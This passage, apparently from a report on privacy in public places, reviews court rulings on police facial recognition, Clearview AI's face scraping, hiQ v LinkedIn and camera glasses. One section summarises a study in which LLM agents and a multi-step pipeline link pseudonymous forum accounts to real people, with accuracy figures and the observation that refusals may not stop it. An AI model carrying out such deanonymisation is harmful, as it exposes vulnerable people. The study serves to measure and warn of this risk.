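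Under one of the force's documents, a watchlist could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought this last category could cover anyone who interested the police. When asked where the cameras could go, the force's lawyer could offer little more than a statement that the force had tried the technology at all types of event, from concerts and sports to indoor arenas. That statement did not limit where the force could use it next. An officer of the right rank could choose any site and did not need a reason to think that anyone on the watchlist would be there.

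All of these sites were public, so there would have been little to dispute under the American aerial cases. The judges accepted that the police, like anyone else, may stand in Queen Street and look at the shoppers, and that they may also take photographs. But they placed live facial recognition between photography and taking fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automatic, used data that the law classes as sensitive, and processed large numbers of people of no interest to the police.

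The last of these points best explains why leaving the location open became a legal defect. The watchlist determines whom the police are looking for, but they process the face of everyone who passes the van. An officer who can park it anywhere can therefore choose to scan people entering a mosque or a trade union meeting without putting any of them on a list. The woman in the green coat shows her face in every street she walks down, but she has no say in which street gets the camera. Only that decision selects her for scanning, so a law that leaves it open has no rule about people like her.

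The judges thought that adequate rules on who could be on a watchlist might sometimes also settle where the police could use the technology, because the police would often choose a place where they had reason to believe people on the list would be.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefit of the two deployments justified the intrusion. He wanted the judges to count everyone who had passed the vans, but they replied that the effect on each unmatched person was negligible and did not become weightier because others were affected too. The mosaic theory adds up many observations of one person, whereas Bridges asked the judges to add up single observations of many people. Their refusal is reasonable for a van that he passed twice in four months. It would be much less convincing for a network of cameras that scanned the same commuter on every corner, because the small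 effects would all fall on her.

### From a Telegram channel to the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that said so. Photographs and a video of Glukhin appeared on a public Telegram channel, where the metro police's anti-extremism unit found them while monitoring the internet. His name did not appear in them, but the unit had his name and address within two days. A week after the protest, officers arrested him at a metro station. By his account, they told him that the metro's face recognition cameras had identified him.

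A Moscow court fined a man 20,000 roubles (about €283) for protesting alone with a cardboard figure. Russians may protest alone without telling the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". The court decided that the figure was one because it had a prop.

The European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights, according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*. The judges first had to decide whether the police had used the technology at all. Glukhin had no proof, because Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly, and because the government did not deny it when asked. A court that wanted firmer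 evidence would accept few such claims, so a limit on facial recognition is hard to enforce unless the police have to log each search.

The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Article 10, on freedom of expression. Glukhin's only offence was failing to give notice, and he had not blocked anyone's way, damaged anything or threatened anyone. The Russian courts had considered only the need to punish that offence.

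The judges also found a violation of Article 8, although Glukhin had protested openly in a crowded metro. The Court had already held that private life includes some of a person's dealings with others in public. The judges called the measures "particularly intrusive" and required the highest level of justification for live recognition. Russia fell far short of this. Its law let officials process faceprints for any kind of legal proceeding, however minor, and the government pointed to no rules on who could authorise a search or how long the data could be kept. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Court protects more strongly than most information. The judges added that identifying peaceful protesters in this way could discourage others from protesting. They awarded him €9,800, although Russia had already left the Convention and stopped answering the Court's letters.

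Cocito (2024) reads *Glukhin v. Russia* as calling facial recognition highly intrusive without ruling it out. The judges said that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends largely on modern methods of identification, and they limited their ruling to Glukhin's case. A murder suspect identified in the same two steps might well have lost a similar case.

The Russian rules on metro security divided stations into areas open to anyone, areas beyond the ticket gates and areas for staff only, and set out what the cameras in each had to be able to do. But the police and the security services could use the data from all of them, so the divisions did not restrict their access. Moscow had about 3,000 cameras with live recognition in 2017 and more than 220,000 by 2022, so the police had little need to decide where to put more.

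### Hexagons on a map of London

In February 2024 live facial recognition near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to his brother, who was on the Met's watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after he allegedly caused Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone.

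Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024 and settled Thompson's claim about the stop, so the case went ahead as a challenge to the new policy. The High Court dismissed it on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

The Metropolitan Police's new policy allows live facial recognition in three cases. The Met may use the cameras to look for people in crime hotspots, or in places where missing people are likely to be. It may use them to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event if it has intelligence of a threat, as it did at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025. It may also use them where specific intelligence suggests that a person it is seeking will be.

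To find hotspots, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores them by the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts each score for the neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or how fast crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its police district. Cameras may also cover the routes into a hotspot within about 300 metres. Footfall is not a criterion. The Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush qualified, with 97 faces a minute passing the camera on one day in 2024, but so did Thornton Heath in south London, with fewer than nine. According to the Met, Blackfriars railway station and Tower Bridge would not qualify, although both are crowded.

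The claimants said these rules still let the police put cameras almost anywhere busy. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots covered 47 percent of London, and that the routes into them brought the total to 85 percent. The Met put hotspots at 25 percent of London, or 7.6 percent after excluding rivers, private buildings and other places where no camera could go. Part of the gap may come from the definition of a hotspot. A hexagon can qualify by its crime rate or by its rise in crime, and if no hexagon qualified both ways, hotspots could cover up to half of London.

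The judges thought neither estimate mattered, because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful or arbitrary. This follows from *Bridges*, where the defect was the lack of any rule about location, not the number of locations. The test therefore does little to limit the spread of cameras, because a police force can satisfy it with a very permissive rule, as long as the rule is clear and officers follow it.

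The policy is more protective about what a place reveals. Officers must treat some sites as inherently sensitive, including hospitals, clinics, places of worship, legal advice centres, polling stations and schools, "because of what attendance at that location potentially reveals about the individual". A stadium hired by a private club may be more sensitive than the same stadium on a match day. Martin and Nissenbaum's respondents cared about this too. Cameras are still allowed near a clinic, but the authorising officer must weigh the greater intrusion and refuse if it is disproportionate. A developer could use the same list for an AI system that answers questions about photographs of crowds, making it more cautious about a queue outside a clinic than a queue for a bus.

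The judges in *Bridges* had hoped that the watchlist would explain the choice of place, but in London the two are only loosely linked. Some people are listed because police suspect them of the kind of crime that made the area a hotspot, while others, such as anyone a court wants, can be on every list in the city. The lists used between September 2024 and May 2025 each held between 13,419 and 19,199 people. The claimants pointed out that some lists from different deployments were exactly the same size, which suggested that the police had reused them. The judges in the London case agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this, but said that it concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was law.

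They also reasoned that if a watchlist justifies scanning a street, adding people to it causes "no more or less intrusion" for passers-by. This is hard to reconcile with National Physical Laboratory tests cited in the same judgment. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000. With 10,000, it wrongly flagged about one in 6,000. A longer list doesn't change how many faces are scanned, but it makes a stop like Thompson's more likely.

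Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge was framed narrowly and left significant questions unanswered. The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate, so the judges ruled only on whether the policy was clear enough to count as law. They refused to consider whether the Met might later add face recognition to London's ordinary CCTV cameras, much as Judge Lewis in Alabama would not speculate about Flock's future network. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that the claimants were set to appeal.

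### Cameras that stay

While the courts were considering cameras on vans, the Met began fixing cameras to lampposts and other street furniture. Officers monitor these cameras remotely, and colleagues on the ground approach the people the system matches. After a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met said in June 2026 that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December.

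Fixed cameras make it harder to decide where live facial recognition may be used. An officer who sends out a van has to justify the site each time, but a camera on a lamppost may keep operating after crime in that hexagon falls out of the top quarter. The policy's safeguards would then depend on someone regularly checking whether the place still qualifies.

Britain has no law written specifically for police use of facial recognition. The Home Office began consulting on one in December 2025, and according to the headline of TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*, the government also admits that it must use the technology proportionately. Campaigners want the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology until Parliament legislates, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports critics'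 complaint that the police are "rushing ahead" without regulation.

Until there is a statute, each force writes its own rules. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, has announced a trial of live facial recognition at London stations. The woman in the green coat could therefore come under the Met's policy on the pavement and British Transport Police's policy in the concourse. Her expectations don't change at the station door, so this context boundary would exist only because two police forces meet there.

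### Arrests, errors and people who stay away

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing "will fail" if the law does not let it use technology to keep pace with criminals (quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The results in Croydon give him some support. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and that the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, has criticised some uses of the technology but agrees that responsible use can help prevent crime.

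The Commission's statistician analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which the Met scanned about 1.7 million people. On average, each deployment found about nine people from a watchlist of some 15,500, or 0.06 percent. Finding nine wanted people in a day or less is good by the standards of ordinary patrols, but the figure doesn't show how many of them officers would have found anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved doing something else.

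False alerts look very rare as a share of faces scanned but fairly common as a share of alerts. Between January and September 2024, the Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces that passed its cameras. But 2.1 percent of its alerts were false, so about one in every 48 people it flagged was the wrong person. The first figure matters to someone walking past the cameras, while the second is more relevant to an officer deciding how firmly to stop a person who has been flagged.

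The Met's record then improved. None of its 453 alerts in the last months of 2024 was false, and twelve were false between January and early October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. Raising the score needed for a match from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024 probably helped. The higher threshold may also have let wanted people walk past unrecognised, but the police cannot count them because nobody knows they were there.

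The figures also miss people who stay away because of the cameras. Carlo gave evidence that she had been active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but stayed away after the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Commission warned of this "chilling effect" and argued that the police need a stronger justification at protests than elsewhere. People who stay away are counted in neither the arrests nor the errors, so a deployment that kept a thousand people away from a march could still have a perfect record.

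One committed campaigner is weak evidence that many people do this, and she knows far more about the cameras than most people who walk past them. The cameras could also have the opposite effect, since the Met asks officers in its policy to consider whether a deployment might reassure people that they can attend an event safely. Surveys before and after a deployment, or attendance counts at comparable events, could test both claims. The High Court judges said that the Commission's concerns might be important but were irrelevant to the legal question before them.

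People who cover their faces to avoid the scan may be stopped by police. In a later statement, Carlo described officers stopping people who had hidden their faces near the cameras, and said that one officer had called it "suspicious activity" while admitting that it was legal. The judges refused to admit the statement because it concerned how the Met applied its policy. If officers do respond this way, a passer-by can safely avoid the scan only by taking another route, which requires knowing about the scan in time.

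### Which places the EU ban covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned live identification by the police, but only in publicly accessible spaces. The Act defines these by who can enter, regardless of who owns them. A space can qualify even if its capacity is limited or entry requires a ticket, as long as an unlimited class of people can buy one. It does not qualify if security law, or a clear decision by its owner, restricts entry to specific people.

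| Place | Publicly accessible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Station concourse | Yes | Anyone may walk in, even if a company owns it |
| Ticketed platform | Yes | Anyone can buy a ticket |
| Stadium on a match day | Yes | Anyone can buy a ticket, until it is full |
| Office lobby | Usually not | The occupier normally admits only staff and people with business there |
| Mall after closing | Usually not | The owner admits only guards, cleaners and other particular people |

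The office lobby and the closed mall depend on details. If the lobby has a café that serves passers-by, the café and the way to it are probably publicly accessible, while the floors behind the badge gates are not. An unlocked door is not enough to make a space publicly accessible, because under the Act's recitals signs or other circumstances can show that the public is not welcome. A closed mall may contain a cinema that runs until midnight or a corridor that people use to reach the station, and those parts remain publicly accessible while the shops are shut. The recitals call for case-by-case decisions, which is sensible for buildings like these but leaves the first judgement to the police.

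Under *Katz*, a person loses protection by going where others can see her. Under the EU definition, by contrast, the ban applies more clearly the more freely strangers can enter a place, because a camera there scans people who have nothing to do with the investigation. Council of Europe guidelines, cited by the European Court of Human Rights in *Glukhin*, follow the same reasoning. They call for public debate, and possibly a moratorium, before anyone uses live recognition in "uncontrolled environments" such as shopping centres, hospitals and schools.

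This rule therefore protects a cleaner on the night shift in the closed mall less than it protected the shoppers that afternoon. Other laws, such as data protection law, still protect her. It would be odd to protect her less when the building is nearly empty if privacy were the only concern, but the ban makes more sense as a limit on scanning crowds.

### The exceptions, and a search the next day

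EU countries may allow live identification for three purposes. The police may use it to look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may use it to try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for someone suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape, armed robbery or grievous bodily injury, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

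A country must first pass a law permitting such uses, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

These conditions would have ruled out the list used in Queen Street, which included everyone suspected of any crime in South Wales. They would also rule out London's lists, which can include people wanted for theft or property damage. Police could perhaps have got permission to look for Thompson's brother, because grievous bodily injury is on the EU's list of offences, but they would have had to justify looking for him in particular. Police could more easily look for the woman in the green coat if she had dementia and had gone missing, because the first exception covers missing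 people even when no one suspects a crime.

The exceptions limit the reasons for a search much more than the number of people scanned. To find one missing person at a station, the system still has to compute a faceprint for everyone who walks through. Under the EU rules, those people are scanned less often and, because the watchlist is short, are less likely to be falsely matched.

The ban also depends on timing. The Act counts identification as live if it happens without significant delay, and includes short delays so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Searching yesterday's recordings comes under the rules for high-risk systems instead. Police who search recordings for a suspect must ask for approval within 48 hours, except when they are making a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches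 with no link to a crime or a missing person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal did not change the live ban or the definition of a publicly accessible space.

Under these rules the police could not have used live facial recognition to catch Glukhin in the metro, because failing to give notice of a protest is not one of the listed crimes. The high-risk rules would probably have stopped the earlier search as well, since his offence was not a criminal one. If he had been a suspect in a criminal case, though, officers could have identified him from his picture on Telegram without asking a judge. It would not have mattered for that step whether he was in a station, in a closed mall or at home, because the photograph was already online.

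## Photographs and profiles posted online

Glukhin's case began with a photograph that anyone could open. The Moscow police had to identify the man in it themselves, but an American company, Clearview AI, sells that kind of search as a product. Whether it may do so depends largely on what it means for a posted photograph to be public. Courts and regulators have given several answers since the *New York Times* brought the company to wide attention in January 2020.

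### How Clearview finds a face

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026) describes how Clearview builds its database. A program called a crawler goes through public pages on sites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube and copies the faces it finds, together with each page's title, link and description. Software computes a faceprint from each image, and Clearview stores everything indefinitely. The company had more than three billion images when Canadian regulators began to investigate it in 2020, and 30 billion by 2023.

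A Clearview client, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a picture of someone. The software returns every stored image with a matching faceprint and a link to the page each came from. The linked page often gives the person's name, so Clearview does not need to know it.

If the crawler reaches the stranger's photograph from the café, it copies the faces of both the friend and the woman in the green coat. An officer who later uploads an old picture of the woman could then learn that she was outside that café. Even if the stranger deletes the post the next morning, Clearview may already have copied it.

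### Is a posted photograph "publicly available"?

Privacy law in British Columbia normally requires a company to get people's consent before collecting information about them. One exception covers information in a publication available to the public, "including a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview argued that the exception covered every public web page. In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec jointly rejected the argument. They reasoned that social media pages change constantly and that users keep some control over what stays on them, which they would lose if everything visible online counted as a publication.

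The Court of Appeal upheld this reading in February 2026. Justice Iyer pointed out that authors write newspapers, whereas users create most of what appears on social media. The neighbouring exceptions support the point, since they let a company copy a telephone or business directory only if the people in it could refuse to be listed.

Control is a good reason to protect people who post pictures of themselves, since they can take them down. This reason is weaker for the woman in the green coat, who has no more control over the stranger's post than she would have over a newspaper photograph. The commissioners' other finding protects her better. They held that Clearview had no purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, partly because its use of the images was unrelated to why people had posted them. That use also put billions of people at risk of misidentification or a data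 breach, although most of them would never be involved in a crime. These reasons apply equally to people in the background and people who posed.

Clearview replied that its purpose was to help the police, and that any harm to a suspect came from the police. The court rejected this argument. A company that sells information to law enforcement is still running a business, and Clearview could not reasonably claim policing as its purpose while denying responsibility for the consequences.

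The commissioner had ordered Clearview to stop serving clients in British Columbia and to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of people there and to delete those it had. Clearview said it could not distinguish these people from others, although it had agreed to similar measures for residents of Illinois, and it did not explain the difference. The Supreme Court of Canada's record of the case, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), shows that Clearview asked for permission to appeal in April 2026.

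### The free-speech defence

In 2025, an Alberta judge, Justice Feasby, reached a similar result for different reasons. He accepted that Alberta's commissioner had read the exception reasonably, but thought the rule itself restricted too much expression, because a law that requires consent to collect almost anything from the web also catches ordinary search engines, which people value. He therefore struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so that "publication" could include what people deliberately make public online. Clearview still lost because it lacked a reasonable purpose. A company with a better purpose may now have more room in Alberta for scraping (automated copying of web pages). The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* found no decision yet on Clearview's challenge in Québec.

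Clearview had also made a free speech argument in the United States. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written consent for face scans, and in May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under that law. The other plaintiffs included groups that work with survivors of domestic and sexual violence, who have reason to fear a search engine for faces. Clearview argued that, much like a search engine, it gathered public photographs, analysed them and reported the results, and that the First Amendment protects all three activities.

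Clearview's free-speech argument has some force, because journalists and researchers also collect public material and draw conclusions from it. The ACLU, which has defended free speech for a century, answered that it objected only to computing faceprints without consent. Illinois law lets anyone look at a photograph, publish it or write about the people in it. In August 2021 a state judge accepted that Clearview's work involved some protected expression, but let the case continue. The judge held that the state's interest in protecting biometric data justified the limited burden on that expression.

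The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to sell or give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its faceprint database. It also agreed not to serve any Illinois agency, including the police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents ask it to block their faces from search results. The settlement therefore restricts who can use the tool rather than which photographs it can search. The woman's former partner could not use it, but a police officer outside Illinois still could. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on the free-speech defence.

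People whose faces are in the database have had less success in getting money. A separate federal class action led to a settlement that offered them a share in the company's future value instead of cash, but an appeals panel rejected it in July 2026. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges thought the deal largely served to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payday. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* adds that no representative of the nationwide class had agreed to the deal's "meager" benefits.

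### Fines without payment

European law has no general exception for public data. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever it appears. The GDPR has stricter rules for faceprints, and their exception for public data covers only what people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which excludes someone caught in the background of another person's photograph. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added a €5.2 million penalty when the company did not show that it had complied with the French regulator's order.

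Clearview has no office in the European Union, denies that the GDPR applies to it, and is not known to have paid any of these fines. A regulator can seize assets in its own country, but American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

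The British case has centred on jurisdiction. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and a tribunal cancelled the fine the following year because the company's clients were foreign governments, whose policing and security work British data protection law does not regulate. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). As 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains, immunity covers officials exercising a state's authority but not commercial activity.

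The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. British law applies to a company abroad if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the issues as the charity Privacy International presented them to the court. The charity argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people. If only its clients do, the judges must decide whether Clearview's work is connected closely enough to that monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts the company outside the law's reach. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denies monitoring anyone and says an order to delete its data could end its business.

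A search that gathers pictures of one person from different years and places is effectively tracking, although Clearview's denial that it tracks people is plausible for a single stored picture. Clearview collects the pictures beforehand so that a client can run such a search in seconds. More than four years after the fine, the British tribunals have still not decided whether collecting them was lawful.

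### The EU ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies whether or not the people pictured posted the images themselves, and it has none of the exceptions that the Act allows the police for live recognition. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

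The ban covers "untargeted" collection of faces, which the European Commission's guidelines describe as using a tool that gathers as many faces as it can without searching for a particular person. A search for pictures of one missing child falls outside the ban, although other laws still apply. Collecting faces to train an image generator also falls outside it if nobody uses the collection to recognise people.

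The ban is likely to stop a European company from copying Clearview. It may have less effect on Clearview itself, because the Act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results someone uses there. An American firm that scrapes European faces from the US and sells only to American police could argue that the Act doesn't cover it. The GDPR may reach further, since its test of monitoring behaviour depends on where the people in the pictures are. The ban also covers only faces, so a company may still gather written profiles under ordinary data protection rules.

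### Why LinkedIn could not keep a scraper out

American courts took a more lenient view of scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. The data company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff other firms were likely to recruit. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop and blocked its access, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it an offence to access a computer "without authorization". A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for hiQ in 2019, and again in 2022 after the Supreme Court asked it to reconsider.

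The judges treated the statute as a law against breaking in. They reasoned that someone who gets past a password without permission may commit an offence under it, but someone who reads a page open to everyone does not, even after receiving a letter withdrawing permission. The ruling was preliminary and decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions, but this interpretation of the law has been influential.

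LinkedIn also argued that its members' privacy was at stake. More than 50 million of them had turned on a setting that stopped the site from telling their contacts when they edited a profile, some presumably to keep their boss from noticing a job search. The judges answered that people might not want to bother their contacts, and that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool for following such changes. This answer addresses LinkedIn's consistency more than the employee's interest. In terms of contextual integrity, someone who updates a profile for recruiters has not agreed to have their employer warned.

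The contrast with Clearview is smaller than it looks, because the two sets of cases involve different legal questions. The American statute concerns whether the scraper was allowed to open the page, while privacy law governs what a company may do with information about a person once it has it. LinkedIn was defending its servers, whereas the commissioners and the ACLU acted for the people in the pictures. LinkedIn sent similar letters to hiQ and Clearview. In California the letter did not make hiQ a trespasser, but the Canadian commissioners counted Clearview's disregard of such letters against it.

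A judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a ban on further scraping. The appeals court had said that contract, copyright or privacy law might still restrain a scraper. For a developer whose AI system looks people up, *hiQ* therefore shows only that opening the page was probably not a computer crime.

### Practical obscurity

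The idea that scattered public information can deserve protection is older than the web. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Most of the entries were already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Supreme Court refused the request because it saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find place by place and a summary held in one computer. It called the protection the records had while scattered "practical obscurity".

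Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman's *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) lists four conditions for a stranger to learn something about a person online: a search can find the information, access to it is open, it is clear whom it concerns, and the reader can understand it. If any of these is missing, the information is to some degree obscure. Clearview met two of the conditions for photographs by making faces searchable and linking them to pages with names.

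### Four settings between open and closed

Online settings all sit on some company's servers, so ownership, which mattered so much for the mall, does not distinguish them. It is more useful to distinguish them by who can get in and what they are for.

A public profile under a person's real name has almost no obscurity, because anyone can find it, read it and see who it is about. The owner usually wants that. Such a profile is the online equivalent of the street. But people write profiles for certain readers, as LinkedIn's members did, and they have not invited companies to turn their photos into faceprints.

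If someone has 200 friends, each with 200 others, a post to friends of friends may reach 40,000 people. It is still not quasi-public, because nobody can join that audience by asking. Readers must be connected to the writer through friends, and outside search engines cannot see the post. The writer has chosen a limit, though a poor one, since most people could not name a hundredth of the people it includes.

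A closed online group of 50,000 people is quasi-public in the same way as a mall if its moderators admit almost anyone who answers a question or two, because a stranger can be reading posts within the hour. The group's purpose matters more than how easy it is to join. Members of a group for people with an illness expect other patients to read their posts and would be dismayed if an insurer did. The login keeps out crawlers, but not an AI agent that browses with a member's account. The member may read each post, but an agent that compiled a list of who has which symptoms would create a record that no ordinary member has.

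Anyone can read the posts on a pseudonymous forum, and only their link to a person is hidden. The forum is quasi-public because a company or a volunteer runs it for a purpose, such as advice on debt or divorce. Of the four settings, this one relies most heavily on the third of Hartzog and Stutzman's conditions, that readers cannot tell whom the information concerns. The latest experiments test whether that condition holds.

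### Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, asked whether language models could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account, as a skilled investigator can. To avoid exposing real people, they used pairs of profiles already known to belong to one person for most tests. In some tests, they took people who had publicly linked an account to their LinkedIn profile, had a model remove the names and links, and checked whether other models could restore the connection. In two large tests on Reddit, they split each user's comments into two profiles, by community or by date, and checked whether models could match them.

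In their simplest test, researchers gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what a person had posted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while an investigator might have needed hours.

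For larger tests, a fixed procedure replaced the agent. One model extracts telling details from a person's posts, such as a job, a city or a hobby. Software converts the details into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar people, and selects the closest candidates. A stronger model then reads the shortlist and chooses one candidate or none. The procedure scores each choice so that a user can discard the doubtful ones.

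Recall is the share of findable people whom the system names correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. Both matter because a cautious system can be right nearly every time it gives an answer but find almost nobody.

| Task | People sought | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News user to real name, by agent | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| Redacted interview to scientist, by agent | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82% |
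| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | About 55% | 90% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Film comments in one Reddit community to comments in others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |

An older method that does not use language models had 0.1 percent recall on the LinkedIn task. The amount a person had written affected the models' results far more than the number of candidates did. Their recall was 68 percent with 1,000 candidates instead of 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 45 percent for a million. In the film test, the models found 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

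Only the interview test involved people whose identities someone had tried to hide. Anthropic had published conversations with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. Of the 33 scientists who had described past research, the agent matched nine to their published work. Lermen and colleagues judged these matches by hand and say they cannot fully verify them.

The high recall figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page has not been trying to hide, and may have left clues that a model removing names would miss. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the precision figures carry over better to careful people, because a cautious attacker has no reason to be wrong about them more often.

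Precision also depends on whether the person is among the candidates at all. If a share π of the people sought have a match, then

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·W + (1 − π)·F)

where T is the rate of correct answers for people who have a match, W the rate of wrong answers for them, and F the rate at which the system names somebody for a person who has none. Suppose T is 50 percent, W is 2 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone has a match, 96 percent of the answers are right. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33 percent are, and most of the people named are innocent bystanders.

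Lermen and colleagues report that their method still finds about 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. That would require the system to name a wrong person only about once for every million people without a match. They tested 5,000 such people, too few to measure a rate that low. Their finding that pseudonyms are cheap to break seems solid, but they do not yet seem to have shown that a mass search would rarely name the wrong person.

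The protection a pseudonym gives now depends roughly on how little a person has written, whereas it used to depend on how little anyone cared to look. Someone who asked one question about debt on a forum is still fairly safe, but someone who has given advice there for ten years, mentioning a town, a trade and two children, may be identifiable for a few dollars. Closed groups and posts to friends of friends have lost less protection because the method needs text that an outsider can collect, so a login that prevents bulk collection now protects people better than a false name does.

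Developers can train assistants to refuse to name people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will stop this method, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They think limiting how fast anyone can download posts may help. A forum for people leaving violent partners could go further and hide old threads from readers without an account, but the people who most need the advice in those threads may be afraid to register.

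## Camera glasses worn among strangers

Cameras in shops, stations and streets are fixed in place, and an owner or a police force is responsible for them. Camera glasses go wherever their wearer goes and look like ordinary eyewear. One pair could film the same woman on the train, in the pharmacy queue and outside the café. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that millions of people buy smart glasses each year, and that Meta makes by far the most popular ones. Anyone filmed by camera glasses is a bystander, a person sensed by a device that someone else controls.

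### What the glasses sense and send

*Smart glasses* (2026), which the French data protection regulator CNIL compiled for the G7 countries' privacy authorities, describes several types. The simplest only play music or make calls. The most common consumer models add a voice assistant and often a camera, and others also show text or images in the lens. Besides cameras and microphones, the glasses may contain GPS and motion sensors.

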